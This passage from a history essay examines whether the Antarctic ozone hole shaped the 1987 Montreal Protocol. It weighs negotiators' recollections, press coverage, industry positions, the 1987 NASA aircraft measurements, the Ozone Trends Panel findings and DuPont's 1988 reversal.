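The large percentage increase in winter added only a small dose, because very little radiation of that wavelength reaches Toronto at that time of year. The record covered only four years, and it ended when ozone was exceptionally low after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines. Patrick Michaels and two other critics pointed out in the same journal that the winter trend depended heavily on a few days of very high readings in March 1993. Their objection weakens the claim of a trend, but not the finding that UV-B rose when ozone fell.

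The first measured damage to living things was to phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the food chain. Raymond Smith and colleagues spent six weeks in the Bellingshausen Sea, west of the Antarctic Peninsula, in the southern spring of 1990. The edge of the ozone hole moved back and forth overhead, so they could compare the same waters under thin and normal ozone. They measured how much UV-B entered the sea and exposed samples of the algae to sunlight with and without it. As ozone thinned, UV-B increased and photosynthesis slowed. In 1992 they estimated that the ozone loss had reduced the algae's growth near the edge of the ice by at least 6 to 12 per cent over the six weeks.

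This was a direct measurement of a biological effect, with a good natural comparison, but it is harder to say how much the effect mattered. The algae in the samples stayed at a fixed depth, whereas currents in the open sea carry them up and down, in and out of the strongest light. The estimate also applied to only one zone and one season. In 1993, Osmund Holm-Hansen and colleagues calculated that the loss over the whole Southern Ocean in a year was well under 1 per cent. Neither team showed that fish, krill or whales had been harmed.

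The evidence of harm to people is weaker. Punta Arenas, in the far south of Chile, is one of the few cities that the edge of the ozone hole sometimes passes over. In the early 1990s newspapers reported blind sheep and sunburnt shepherds in the region. In 1995 Oliver Schein and colleagues reported no increase in eye or skin complaints during periods of low ozone. They calculated that the hole had added only about 1 per cent to the yearly dose of UV-B, because it passed over for a few days in spring, when the sun is still fairly low.

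Jaime Abarca, a dermatologist in Punta Arenas, and the physicist Claudio Casiccia later reviewed the region's skin cancers from 1987 to 2000 and found 173 cases. The yearly rate of the common types rose 46 per cent between the first seven years and the second, from 5.43 to 7.94 per 100,000 people. The melanoma rate rose from 1.22 to 1.91.

The increase is large, but the study cannot show that ozone loss caused it. There were only about a dozen cases a year, and the melanoma figures come from about thirty patients in total. Skin cancer usually takes decades to develop, so a hole that appeared around 1980 should have had little effect by the 1990s. An ageing population, holidays in sunnier places and doctors who had learned to look for the disease could each have raised the rate. The study also had no comparison group from a similar region outside the hole's reach. If the common skin cancers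 respond to UV-B as the EPA assumed, a 1 per cent increase in the yearly dose would have raised their number by 1 to 3 per cent, far less than 46 per cent.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months after British scientists reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica, but before anyone had established that CFCs were the cause. Losses over the northern latitudes were reported six months after the signing, and the first measurements of harm to plankton came three years after it. Even the data from Punta Arenas, gathered over the thirteen years after the signing, do not establish that ozone loss injured people.

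## Whether the ozone hole drove the Montreal Protocol

Richard Benedick and Robert Reinstein, who negotiated for the United States in Montreal, later gave different accounts of the ozone hole's role in the talks. Benedick, the chief negotiator, said that most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly and that the treaty rested on theory. Reinstein, his alternate, who came from the US trade office, called its discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training (ADST).

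Historians and political scientists agree that the ozone hole was discovered before the Montreal Protocol was signed, but they still disagree about whether the discovery helped bring the treaty about.

### The case that the hole mattered little

Benedick argued that the ozone hole was little use as evidence during the talks, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. The case for controls rested on forecasts, and the models predicted no global ozone loss for at least another twenty years if emissions stayed at existing levels. In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick added that scientists did not prove the role of CFCs in the hole until March 1988, six months after the signing.

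Benedick already held this view in January 1988, when he wrote an article for the Washington Post titled "The Ozone Treaty: Acting Before the Disaster". The Ozone Trends Panel had not yet reported, although preliminary results from the research aircraft over Antarctica had been public for three months. The political scientist Peter Haas cites the article in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992).

Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, likewise credited governments with acting before there was proof. Andersen and colleagues write that policymakers "listened to science and acted". A Canadian textbook from Macmillan treats the treaty as an example of the precautionary principle because it came before Susan Solomon published her definitive studies in 1988.

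These accounts are right that nobody had proved what caused the hole, but that is only weak evidence that the hole had no influence. People may worry more about a loss they can't explain than about one they understand, and Benedick himself called the hole alarming.

Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, makes the stronger claim that the British discovery had a "negligible impact" on the negotiations. He cites Scott Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* and Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* for this claim, and he relies on Benedick for most of his account of the talks. His agreement with Benedick therefore adds little independent support.

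Haas instead emphasizes the role of an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials who shared an understanding of the problem and wanted controls. They collected information, passed it to governments and manufacturers, and helped shape how strict the rules were and when they came. He thinks they were most successful in influencing the American government and DuPont, the largest producer. Haas interviewed more than 35 people between 1988 and 1990 and used files from UNEP and the State Department.

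His argument is consistent with either side of the dispute. He writes that emerging evidence that CFCs were depleting ozone prompted the network of experts to push for regulation, but they may have persuaded officials with forecasts, the ozone hole, or both.

### The case that it mattered a great deal

Popular histories usually present the ozone hole as the cause of the Montreal Protocol. According to Reason, "concern about the Antarctic ozone hole" led governments to the 1987 agreement. ADST's introduction to Reinstein's recollections makes the same connection, and Discover's *Why the Ozone Hole Prompted Global Action* says the treaty followed "only two years later".

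Governments had already chosen 1987 as the target year for the treaty in a resolution they passed in Vienna, two months before the discovery of the ozone hole became public, so the treaty's speed is poor evidence that the hole drove it. If the hole had an effect, it more likely influenced what the treaty required than its date.

In *Ozone and climate governance* (Grundmann, 2018), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann explains how the ozone hole might have influenced the Protocol. He writes that people first pictured ozone loss as a fabric slowly wearing thin, but in 1986 began to picture a hole. The new image made the problem seem urgent, and it held policymakers' attention partly because nobody had expected it.

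The discovery also changed the standing of the people calling for controls. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) reports that many of Sherwood Rowland's colleagues had considered him an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. His credibility rose after the discovery, and he extended his earlier demand for a ban on CFCs in spray cans to a general ban.

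Even so, Grundmann does not credit the treaty to the hole alone. He believes that a visible international network of campaigners, including scientists like Rowland, decided the controversy by alarming the public. The hole made their warnings more credible. He agrees with Benedick that governments acted under uncertainty, with no accepted explanation of the hole when they signed. But Benedick thinks an international scientific consensus was essential in moving governments to act, while Grundmann thinks public concern mattered much more.

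The political scientist Karen Litfin also doubts that scientific agreement was enough. According to *Science backs the politically correct*, India Environment Portal's review of her book, she argues that the outcome depended on a contest between rival bodies of knowledge, in which it was central how the science was framed and interpreted. If she is right, a discovery can affect policy before anyone has explained it. The models of 1986 still forecast slow, moderate ozone loss, but they had failed to predict the hole, so officials who knew this had reason to trust the forecasts less.

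Reinstein's testimony supports this side, but it has weaknesses. He says the Nordic countries and New Zealand were especially concerned because ozone loss was greatest near the poles, but Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed limits on CFCs before the hole was public knowledge. He also remembers ozone loss at the North Pole as background to the talks, although scientists had not established it by then. He dates the 50 per cent cut to 1992, but it was due in 1998. He was speaking long afterwards, and he probably mixed in things he learned later.

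Benedick's recollections have the same problem. He wrongly told the Senate that the British had measured the hole with balloons and that satellite computers had automatically rejected the low readings. He had no obvious motive for these mistakes, but he did have a motive to stress foresight, since negotiators look better if their treaty anticipated a disaster than if it responded to bad news. Newspapers and the actions of governments and companies at the time provide evidence that depends less on memory.

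### What the news coverage shows

If the hole created public pressure, news coverage should have grown after 1985. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that there was little public pressure. It cites a United Nations history, according to which the American, British, Chinese and Soviet press published very few stories about ozone from 1977 to 1985. The New York Times published about 20 in 1982, and ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that in every other year of the period.

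These figures show that governments began work on a protocol without much public attention. They cannot show whether the ozone hole changed the level of attention, because the count ends in the year the hole became news.

Dialogue Earth also cites a more relevant poll. In December 1987 and January 1988, Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half expressed serious concern. It therefore seems unlikely that public fear forced the government to act. But the poll took place after the signing, when some people may have thought the problem was solved. Paul Brodeur reported in the New Yorker that public concern had similarly "virtually disappeared" after the aerosol ban. The source notes to *The Parrot and the Igloo*, a book about climate change denial, quote the passage.

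In their study of American national news, *Sounding the Global Alarm* (1993), Allan Mazur and Jinling Lee conclude that the New York Times and a few other organisations put the global environment on the country's agenda in the late 1980s, largely by accident. Several environmental stories became prominent at about the same time, and each drew attention to the others. In a later article, Mazur dates the heavy coverage to 1987–90 and notes that experts had known about the hazards for years.

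Going by those dates, the increase in coverage began in the year of the treaty, and most of it came after the treaty was signed. That was too late to explain why the United States proposed deep cuts in November 1986, though the coverage may have helped during the last months of bargaining.

Press coverage could have an effect without reaching everyone. Brodeur's long New Yorker article on ozone appeared in June 1986, and that November the New York Times reported a draft EPA forecast of more skin cancer. Haas cites a headline in Britain's Observer from 6 September 1987, "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made". It appeared ten days before the signing, while the research aircraft were still flying into the hole.

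Winfried Lang, who chaired the talks, recalled in a passage that Grundmann quotes that the American delegation kept in constant contact with the media to build "a climate of public expectations" and so push reluctant governments towards large cuts. Lang left open whether this moved the European Community or whether its members had reconsidered for themselves.

American environmental groups also campaigned in Britain, and from early 1987 their work led to television interviews, newspaper articles and questions in Parliament. Benedick wrote in his book that in April the British government asked the State Department to restrain them, which suggests that the campaign was having some effect. Benedick's own account thus gives some reason to doubt that scientific consensus was what counted.

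Grundmann's own press count is less useful, partly because the numbers are tiny. He found eight articles in the New York Times in the weeks before the signing and only two in the German press, and he links the difference to the American government's greater activity. But West Germany was one of the stricter members of the Community, and Nature reported in May 1987 that the country was working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000. Its government had evidently acted with little press coverage, at least in those final weeks.

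None of these studies separates news stories about the ozone hole from those about forecasts of skin cancer. The coverage shows that campaigners could put pressure on governments in 1986 and 1987, but not how much of that pressure was due to the hole.

### How the American and European positions moved

In January 1985 the United States and its allies in the Toronto Group were asking mainly for limits on spray cans. By November 1986 the US government wanted to freeze the most damaging chemicals and then cut them in stages by as much as 95 per cent. This was the largest change in any major government's position, and it came after the discovery of the ozone hole.

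Militello describes how American officials reached their negotiating position. In the summer of 1986, President Reagan's Domestic Policy Council began working intensively on the issue. Officials dropped the 1985 proposal because most countries would reject it. They decided instead to limit total emissions and let the market determine which uses to give up first. In November, with the support of the EPA, NASA, the budget office and several other agencies, the State Department issued "Circular 175", which set out this position.

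The reasons Militello lists are practical and do not depend on observations of ozone over Antarctica. CFC-113 and halons also threatened ozone, so limits on CFC-11 and CFC-12 would not be enough. Countries that joined the treaty would have to make up for those that stayed out. Manufacturers would invest in substitutes only if they expected a large fall in CFC production, and early substitutes would discourage other countries from building new CFC plants.

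That does not show that officials ignored the hole, since Militello's account of these meetings comes mainly from Benedick. The hole could have had some influence on the officials, because they began their detailed work months after newspapers printed the satellite map.

Too much else changed in the same period to attribute the protocol to the ozone hole alone. CFC emissions had started to rise quickly again. An international scientific assessment came out in 1986, and governments compared forecasts and possible controls at UNEP workshops in May and September of that year.

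In *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances*, Mitchell (1995) turned this difficulty into a classroom exercise. He gave students an undated timeline of developments in science, industry, environmental groups, the press and American policy, and asked at which point they would have expected governments to agree on binding cuts. This helps correct for hindsight, since anyone who knows that the treaty came in 1987 can find a cause in almost any row of the timeline.

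Britain is a better test of the hole's influence because British scientists discovered it. The British government was still among those most opposed to strict controls, which suggests that the news alone was not enough to persuade it. According to Benedick's 2001 address, Britain stopped paying for the Antarctic ozone research in 1985, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American industry body, took over the funding. The association did not want controls either, but its members wanted the uncertainty settled so that they could plan.

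Lang's view of the talks in early 1987 also counts against a simple explanation. On 28 February, when the hole had been public knowledge for 21 months, the New York Times reported him as saying that governments could feasibly cut CFCs by no more than 10 to 20 per cent over the next decade. Less than seven months later, they agreed to cut them by 50 per cent, so either Lang was too pessimistic or something else had changed.

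One change was in who drafted the European Community's negotiating positions. The previous, current and next chairs of its council of environment ministers drafted them together, and each country held the chair for six months. Britain had been chair in the second half of 1986, so it left this group in the middle of 1987. Haas notes that the group could support stricter controls without Britain, although Britain could still block a decision in the full council. This change resulted from the rotation schedule, and it may have mattered as much in the last months as anything scientists had found.

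American officials were also divided. By June 1987 many governments were willing to accept a freeze and a first cut of 20 per cent, but a further cut of 30 per cent was still in dispute. The State Department and the EPA wanted this second cut to take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. Militello reports that no other American agency supported this when officials drew up the final options for the president. The other agencies had had two years to learn about the hole, but it had not persuaded them that the second cut should be automatic.

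### Why American industry changed its position in 1986

The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy represented about 500 American producers and users of CFCs. Companies founded it in 1980 to oppose regulation, but in 1986 it endorsed an international agreement. DuPont also supported international limits that year, before deciding in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

Richard Barnett, the Alliance's chairman, explained its position in the New York Times on 16 November 1986. *The Parrot and the Igloo* quotes him as saying that industry would support international action but resist "premature, unilateral action" by American officials. He argued that controls in the United States alone would do little for the environment and could seriously harm American competitiveness. He said that American equipment worth more than $128 billion depended on CFCs.

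American companies were concerned about competition and complained that the aerosol ban had given European producers an unfair advantage. A treaty would at least bind their rivals too, and Grundmann regards the companies' demand for equal rules as important in the talks. Militello adds that the companies had received bad publicity and expected an international agreement to be milder than American law. He also credits the 1986 scientific assessment with influencing the Alliance's position.

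Barnett's article appeared about a month after scientists at McMurdo announced that a chemical process was probably responsible for the hole, and eleven days after the New York Times reported the EPA's cancer forecast. Either could have persuaded companies that regulation was now likely. The chemical association paid for Antarctic research, which shows that at least part of the industry took the hole seriously as a business risk. Barnett's stated reasons were about foreign competitors, but he had an obvious interest in presenting the change as reasonable and voluntary.

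Another explanation for the treaty is that DuPont wanted to sell substitutes. Dialogue Earth reports that in 1976 the company identified HFC-134a as a replacement for its main CFC product, and that in 1980 it patented a way to make it. It applied for more than 20 further patents on alternatives around the time of the treaty. Reinstein remembers the talks as partly a contest between companies ready to enter the new market and companies, such as Britain's ICI, that were not.

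Grundmann disagrees, writing in *Transnational Environmental Policy* that he found no evidence that DuPont had a technological lead over its competitors. The patents do not settle whether it had one, because a company can patent a process long before it has a working factory. They also do not explain why DuPont, which had its process by 1980, did not support international controls until 1986. The remark that Dialogue Earth quotes about a "billion-pound market" for alternatives dates from 1988, when the treaty already existed.

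Litfin, whom Dialogue Earth quotes, seems closer to the truth in calling the relationship between regulation and substitutes a "chicken-and-egg situation". Companies would not develop substitutes unless they expected regulation, and many people would not accept regulation unless they expected substitutes.

The structure of the CFC industry and the availability of substitutes made a treaty easier to reach. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, according to the political scientist Robert Falkner, whom Grundmann quotes. In an earlier chapter on business and the ozone layer, Falkner (2005) argues that global corporations were part of the solution as well as the problem. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* credits both the substitutes and the small number of parties involved. But the industry was also small in 1980, so these conditions cannot explain why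 companies changed their minds six years later.

### Law, costs and trade

American companies had a particular reason to fear unilateral controls. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned for a ban on CFC aerosols ten years earlier, sued the EPA for not regulating the remaining uses of CFCs. Morris credits a petition by the environmental lawyer Alan Miller with forcing the EPA to adopt its plan to protect the ozone layer, "long before the ozone depletion science was certain".

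The lawsuit was the pressure on Washington least influenced by the ozone hole. It began before the British scientists published their results, and it rested on ten years of theory and on the Clean Air Act, which did not require proof of ozone loss.

The State Department argued for a strong treaty inside the administration, warning that if the talks failed, the EPA would have to regulate American companies alone. It also argued that the United States would lose credibility by refusing to sign a treaty it had promoted, and that both parties in Congress supported the agreement. Senators had introduced two ozone bills in 1987. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing that May whether his bills had helped in the negotiations, Benedick said they had.

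Interior Secretary Donald Hodel led the opposition. He questioned whether safe substitutes would be available, wanted every country to bear the same costs, and proposed waiting until scientists agreed. Then newspapers heard that his department favoured "personal protection" against ultraviolet radiation, meaning hats and sunglasses. A New York Times editorial on 31 May 1987 asked whether cows would wear them too. Benedick recalled that officials opposed to environmental regulation tried that year to have him replaced as chief negotiator.

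An analysis by the president's Council of Economic Advisers also helped the treaty's supporters. It compared the cost of controls with the value of preventing skin cancer, and Militello reports that it strengthened agreement within the administration. The EPA's risk assessment had left the ozone hole out of its calculations, so supporters could make an economic case for the treaty without mentioning Antarctica. Reagan, who had great confidence in Secretary of State George Shultz, eventually sided with the State Department.

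Much of the bargaining between governments was about trade. The United States wanted to limit each country's consumption of CFCs, while the European Community wanted to limit only production. European companies exported about 40 per cent of what they made, Reinstein recalled, so under the European plan they could have kept supplying their home market by cutting exports. Countries that relied on imports would have borne the shortage.

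Reinstein and a friend at the European Commission worked out a compromise over dinner. The treaty would limit both production and consumption, but would let companies combine production in fewer plants instead of running each one below capacity. Neither man could propose this because their governments had instructed them to hold opposite positions, so they asked a Swedish delegate to do it. The Europeans accepted fairly easily. The EPA objected until the final session in Montreal, and Reinstein overruled it because, he said, the United States needed a treaty that everyone could accept.

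The negotiations could have failed over this dispute. Evidence about the hole would not have helped settle it, because both sides could believe that CFCs were dangerous and still disagree about who should lose sales.

### The official case and the pressure to sign

Benedick and Reinstein may both be largely right, because they describe different things. Benedick describes the official case for the treaty, which rested on forecasts of ozone loss and the harm it would cause. American documents support him, since the EPA explicitly set the hole aside and the Domestic Policy Council relied on the EPA's figures. Reinstein describes an event that affected the negotiators.

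Negotiators had good reason to leave the hole out of the official case even if it worried them. When the talks ended in September 1987, scientists had not yet ruled out a natural cause, especially winds. If Benedick had based his argument on the hole and its cause had turned out to be natural, his opponents could have dismissed the whole treaty. The forecasts were also uncertain, but they did not depend on a single unexplained observation. The fact that the official reasoning left out the hole is therefore only weak evidence that it had no effect.

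The discovery could still have influenced officials in other ways. It gave them a reason to distrust reassuring models, and it gave Rowland and other campaigners a more receptive audience. It may also have convinced companies that stricter rules were coming. All of this is plausible, and some of it is likely, but the direct evidence is mostly recollections and changes that had several possible causes.

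Those who have weighed these causes also have positions to defend. Haas developed the idea of the epistemic community and found that one had been influential. Grundmann has long argued against the belief that scientific consensus drives policy, and *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol* (Grundmann, 1998) rejects explanations based only on expert agreement or only on company profits. Dialogue Earth wants climate policy to begin with technology and finds that ozone policy did. Their evidence is still useful, but each account gives the most weight to the cause its author was already interested in.

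The ozone hole most likely strengthened the treaty by making deep cuts easier to demand and harder to refuse. How much it did so depends on what governments would have signed without it. The hole was not needed to start the talks, because governments had agreed to continue them before they knew of it. Britain's resistance shows that the hole was also not enough to produce the treaty by itself.

### If scientists had found the hole in 1990

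If nobody had noticed the decline in Antarctic ozone until 1990, governments would probably still have met in Montreal in 1987 or soon afterwards. The Vienna resolution gave them the mandate, and the lawsuit, the growth in CFC production and American industry's wish for equal rules would all have remained. Hodel might have had a better chance of delaying the treaty if fewer people had been paying attention, but most of the State Department's arguments to the president would have been just as strong.

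Without the ozone hole, the treaty would probably have been weaker. The most likely result seems to be a freeze followed by a 20 per cent cut. In February 1987 Lang thought 20 per cent was the most governments could manage, even though he knew about the hole. According to the State Department and the EPA, companies could have met that target through recycling and more careful use. Only the further 30 per cent cut would have forced them to develop substitutes. The Community, Japan, the Soviet Union and several American agencies resisted that further cut, so a little less pressure would have made the most difference there. Governments might have left it out or made it depend on a later vote.

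This is a guess, and it could be wrong in either direction. Lang underestimated what governments would accept, and whatever changed after February might have produced the second cut even without the hole. But if the hole was already raising expectations when he spoke, governments that didn't know about it might not have agreed even to 20 per cent.

At first, the weaker treaty would have placed nearly the same requirements on companies as the real one. The second cut was not due until July 1998, so a discovery in 1990 would have left eight years to add it before the treaties' written requirements diverged.

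The lost time would have mattered more. Companies would have had less reason to invest in substitutes in 1987, and the 1986 and 1987 Antarctic expeditions to explain the hole would not have taken place. If everything after 1987 had happened three years later, factories would have made roughly three more years' worth of CFCs at the 1987 rate. Mégie estimated that each such year added about five years to the recovery, which implies that the ozone layer would have taken about fifteen years longer to heal.

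## The 1987 aircraft measurements and the tightening of the treaty

While delegates in Montreal were settling the last terms of the treaty, two NASA research aircraft were flying from the southern tip of Chile into the ozone hole. Their measurements persuaded nearly all the remaining sceptics that CFCs had caused the hole. NASA released the first results two weeks after the signing, so the results could have influenced the 1987 agreement only if someone had told the delegates early.

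### The flights from Punta Arenas

The scientists at McMurdo could observe the sky from only one spot on the ground, and they had not convinced supporters of the air-movement theory. The Stony Brook team had also weakened its case by revising its nitrous oxide figures upwards, which made some critics doubt its chlorine readings too. Zurer (1987) reported in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the two camps had shouted at each other at a NASA meeting that June.

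In August 1987, about 160 scientists, engineers and technicians gathered in Punta Arenas, at 53° south, for an expedition to measure chlorine monoxide and ozone together inside the ozone hole. The Chemical Manufacturers Association helped pay for it.

The ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, carried a pilot and 14 experiments into the ozone hole. It followed the Antarctic Peninsula southwards because a pilot who came down in the sea would have survived only a few minutes. On the first flight, on 17 August, the pilot had to turn back at 67° south when the air reached −90°C, the temperature at which the fuel would start to freeze. Tuck (2017), the mission's project scientist, gives this account in *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*.

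The other aircraft, a converted DC-8 airliner, could fly to the South Pole and back. It carried seven experiments beneath the hole, and some of its instruments pointed upwards, including a laser that mapped the ozone overhead. Satellite maps reached Punta Arenas within three or four hours and showed the crews where the edge of the hole was.

On a typical flight, the ER-2 cruised to 72° south at an altitude of about 18 kilometres, descended to about 13, then turned north and climbed back to 18. It crossed the edge of the ozone hole twice, carrying an instrument built by James Anderson and William Brune of Harvard. The instrument mixed nitric oxide into the incoming air to convert chlorine monoxide into chlorine atoms, then counted the atoms by the ultraviolet light they scattered.

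Chlorine monoxide followed the same pattern on flight after flight, according to *In situ observations of ClO in the Antarctic*, a summary of the 12 flights. Its concentration was about 10 parts per trillion near 55° south and 50 at 60° south, then rose tenfold within a few degrees of latitude near 65° south.

### The flight of 16 September

The best-known measurements come from 16 September 1987. As the ER-2 entered the ozone hole, chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level and ozone fell sharply.

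That was indeed the day governments signed the protocol. The flight log in Krueger, Ardanuy and colleagues (1988), *The 1987 Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment*, has the ER-2 making its ninth flight from Punta Arenas on 16 September and the DC-8 its eighth. (Gallagher (1992), in *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, puts the signing on 17 September, but the treaty carries the earlier date.)

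The graph alone would have been good evidence but not decisive. Strong winds separate the air over Antarctica from the air around it, so any two gases might change at that boundary without one having affected the other. The earlier flights helped to rule this out. A graph in NOAA's *Research Overview* shows that on 23 August chlorine monoxide had already risen steeply south of 65°, while ozone stayed nearly level. The ozone disappeared later, after the sun came back.

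Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989), in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex*, traced the loss over ten flights. About 15 per cent of the ozone in the high-chlorine region had gone by late August, and 75 per cent by late September. That is a loss of roughly 4 per cent of the remaining ozone each day. They compared readings along surfaces that air tends to follow as it moves, to avoid mistaking a change of height for a chemical change.

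The speed of the loss provided another test. In *Free radicals within the Antarctic vortex* (1991), Anderson, Darin Toohey and Brune used the measured amounts of chlorine monoxide and bromine monoxide to calculate how fast ozone should disappear, then compared that with the observed rate. They counted this as one of three lines of evidence linking CFCs to the hole. Air movement could conceivably have produced a similar map of low ozone, but there was no reason to expect it to lower ozone at the rate calculated from chlorine chemistry.

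The amount of chlorine also suggested an industrial source. Anderson's instrument recorded up to 1.3 parts per billion of chlorine monoxide. Natural sources supply about 0.6 parts per billion of chlorine in all its forms. Even if all the natural chlorine had become chlorine monoxide, it would have accounted for less than half of the highest reading.

The winds and the cold still mattered because they created the conditions for the chemistry. But by May 1988, when the scientists presented their full results in Snowmass, Colorado, the argument over the main cause had ended. Zurer (1988), in *Studies on Ozone Destruction Expand Beyond Antarctica*, reported that people who had insisted a year earlier that natural air movements were the main cause had conceded.

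### Whether Montreal had advance word

Before the conference met, Robert Watson, who led the project for NASA, had set the date for releasing the results. In late August, a reporter in Punta Arenas asked him why there was so much mystery about the work. He said that it would be risky to give out data the team did not yet understand, and that there would be press conferences in Santiago and Washington on 30 September. The interview appeared in La Prensa Austral's *Si el hoyo de ozono crece en su tamaño estarían afectados* (1987).

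Benedick was right about the timing, and NASA kept to that date. NOAA's *Publications*, a list of the mission's documents, includes a fact sheet of initial findings dated 30 September 1987. In *Cable State 319737 to All Diplomatic*, the State Department told its embassies about the preliminary findings and noted that they had come two weeks after governments adopted the protocol.

Tuck nevertheless writes that the results had "an immediate impact" on the Montreal meeting. He knew the mission as well as anyone, but he was writing thirty years later and names no delegate, message or change in the text. A leak was possible. The ER-2 had made eight of its twelve flights by the time the conference opened on 14 September, its instruments had been measuring high chlorine since August, and the base had telephone and fax lines to the United States. But there is no evidence that anyone used these lines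 to brief the delegates. Governments had also been arguing over the second cut, the hardest to agree on, since at least June.

Delegates could have known about older evidence. While the aircraft were still flying, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA centre in California, issued *Chlorine linked to annual depletion of atmospheric ozone* (1987), which described infrared measurements made from McMurdo in 1986. A delegate who already believed that CFCs had caused the hole could have based that belief on those measurements. The aircraft measurements, which settled the question, came too late to help produce the 1987 treaty.

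Even the results NASA released that autumn were less clear-cut than they seem in hindsight. The scientists stressed in their end-of-mission statement, *Airborne antarctic ozone experiment (AAOE-87)*, that they would normally have taken months or years to disclose such findings, and were doing so early because the public was worried. The Press's *Ozone layer loss worst on record* (1987) reports that James Margitan, a NASA manager, told reporters in New Zealand on 1 October that both chemistry and weather had caused the hole. He described a patch where ozone had dropped dramatically within 24 hours on 5 September, too fast for any chemical process he could think of.

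The satellite data support him. At Marambio, an Argentine base off the tip of the peninsula, ozone fell from 267 to 225 Dobson units between 4 and 5 September, a loss of 16 per cent in a day. Winds must have brought in air that had already lost ozone or had never held much. This shows why a careful scientist might have hesitated that October, though it did not contradict Anderson's finding of a loss that continued for weeks.

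### The Ozone Trends Panel

Watson had also assembled more than 100 scientists to find out whether ozone was declining outside Antarctica. In 1986 a report based on Nimbus-7 satellite data had suggested that ozone was falling worldwide by about 1 per cent a year. This was far more than any model predicted, so either the models or the satellite data had to be badly wrong.

The panel compared the satellite's readings with those of Dobson instruments on the ground beneath its path. The satellite's readings had drifted as its instrument aged, so the panel corrected them to match the ground stations' readings. But some stations had maintained their instruments much better than others. The panel discarded the worst records and adjusted others for dates when the staff had recalibrated or replaced an instrument. It then allowed for natural changes, such as the solar cycle.

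On 15 March 1988 the panel announced that ozone had declined over the populated northern latitudes between 1969 and 1986:

| Latitude | Change over the whole year | Change in winter |
|---|---|---|
| 53–64° north | −2.3% | −6.2% |
| 40–52° north | −3.0% | −4.7% |
| 30–39° north | −1.7% | −2.3% |

The middle band includes New York, Paris and Beijing's northern suburbs. These losses were much smaller than those over Antarctica, but they affected hundreds of millions of people, and the models had not predicted them so soon.

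The panel concluded that the weight of evidence "strongly indicates" that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic loss. It was less certain about the rest of the world, saying only that the decline might be wholly or partly due to the increase in trace gases, chiefly CFCs. Benedick later told the Senate that the findings had implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute". That is fair for Antarctica but too strong for the northern losses, which the panel had observed without establishing their cause.

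Some scientists objected to how the panel had treated the old records. At Snowmass, Wayne Evans of Canada's weather service called the changes to the Dobson data "politically unacceptable and scientifically unacceptable". Robert Orfeo of Allied-Signal, a CFC producer, said that industry wanted to analyse the raw data itself. Zurer found that most atmospheric scientists there accepted the method. Correcting a record for a known change of instrument is ordinary practice. Later measurements also supported the panel. Gallagher notes that in April 1991 NASA finished analysing more than eleven years of satellite data and found that northern ozone was disappearing two to five times faster than models had predicted.

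### DuPont changes its mind

DuPont had promised in the 1970s to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. Early in 1988 three American senators asked it to keep that promise. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused, writing that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. The panel announced its findings eleven days later, and on 24 March DuPont said it would phase out CFCs.

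DuPont's reversal is perhaps the decision in the ozone story most clearly linked to a particular piece of evidence, the panel's findings. The company had known about the Antarctic hole for almost three years and about the aircraft results for more than five months, yet it still said no on 4 March. Its patents and market position were the same when it changed its mind on 24 March. One of its own scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked on the panel, so managers could ask someone they trusted whether the findings were sound.

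Commercial reasons made DuPont's decision easier. The protocol was already going to halve the market for CFCs in rich countries, and DuPont was better placed than many smaller firms to sell whatever replaced them. This helps explain why it could give up CFCs, but not why it did so three weeks after refusing. Its competitors had the same report, and in May Orfeo was still asking for the raw data.

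### Why a 50 per cent cut was not enough

Halving production from its 1987 level would have left about 500,000 tonnes of CFCs a year. Mégie estimated that the stratosphere could absorb 200,000 tonnes a year while chlorine stayed below two parts per billion, so he calls the protocol "half a solution".

It is harder to say how high chlorine would have risen. Mégie writes that constant production of 400,000 tonnes a year would eventually bring it to about nine parts per billion, but that doesn't fit well with his own limit. The stratosphere breaks down CFCs in proportion to the amount present, so doubling a steady rate of production should roughly double the chlorine from CFCs. If 200,000 tonnes leads to two parts per billion, including about 0.55 from natural sources, then 400,000 should lead to about 3.5, and the 500,000 tonnes left by the protocol to a little over four.

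At Snowmass, Peter Usher of UNEP gave a higher estimate of six or seven parts per billion of chlorine under the protocol. Much of the difference is probably due to chlorine from solvents the treaty did not cover and from growing use in developing countries, which a simple halving of CFCs leaves out. Under any of these estimates, chlorine would have ended up above its level in 1987, when it was about three parts per billion and the hole was the worst yet recorded.

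The hole gave negotiators a new target. Before 1988 they had mostly asked how much ozone a given cut would save by the middle of the 21st century. Scientists then told them that holding chlorine steady would make the Antarctic loss permanent, and that the hole would close only if chlorine fell back to two parts per billion. Usher concluded that repairing the hole would require "almost a total ban".

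### London, 1990, and Copenhagen, 1992

The tightening began before the treaty took effect. By May 1988 only the United States and Mexico had ratified it, but UNEP was already planning to finish the first scientific review by mid-1989 instead of 1990. Usher attributed the earlier date to new data on Antarctica and on global ozone.

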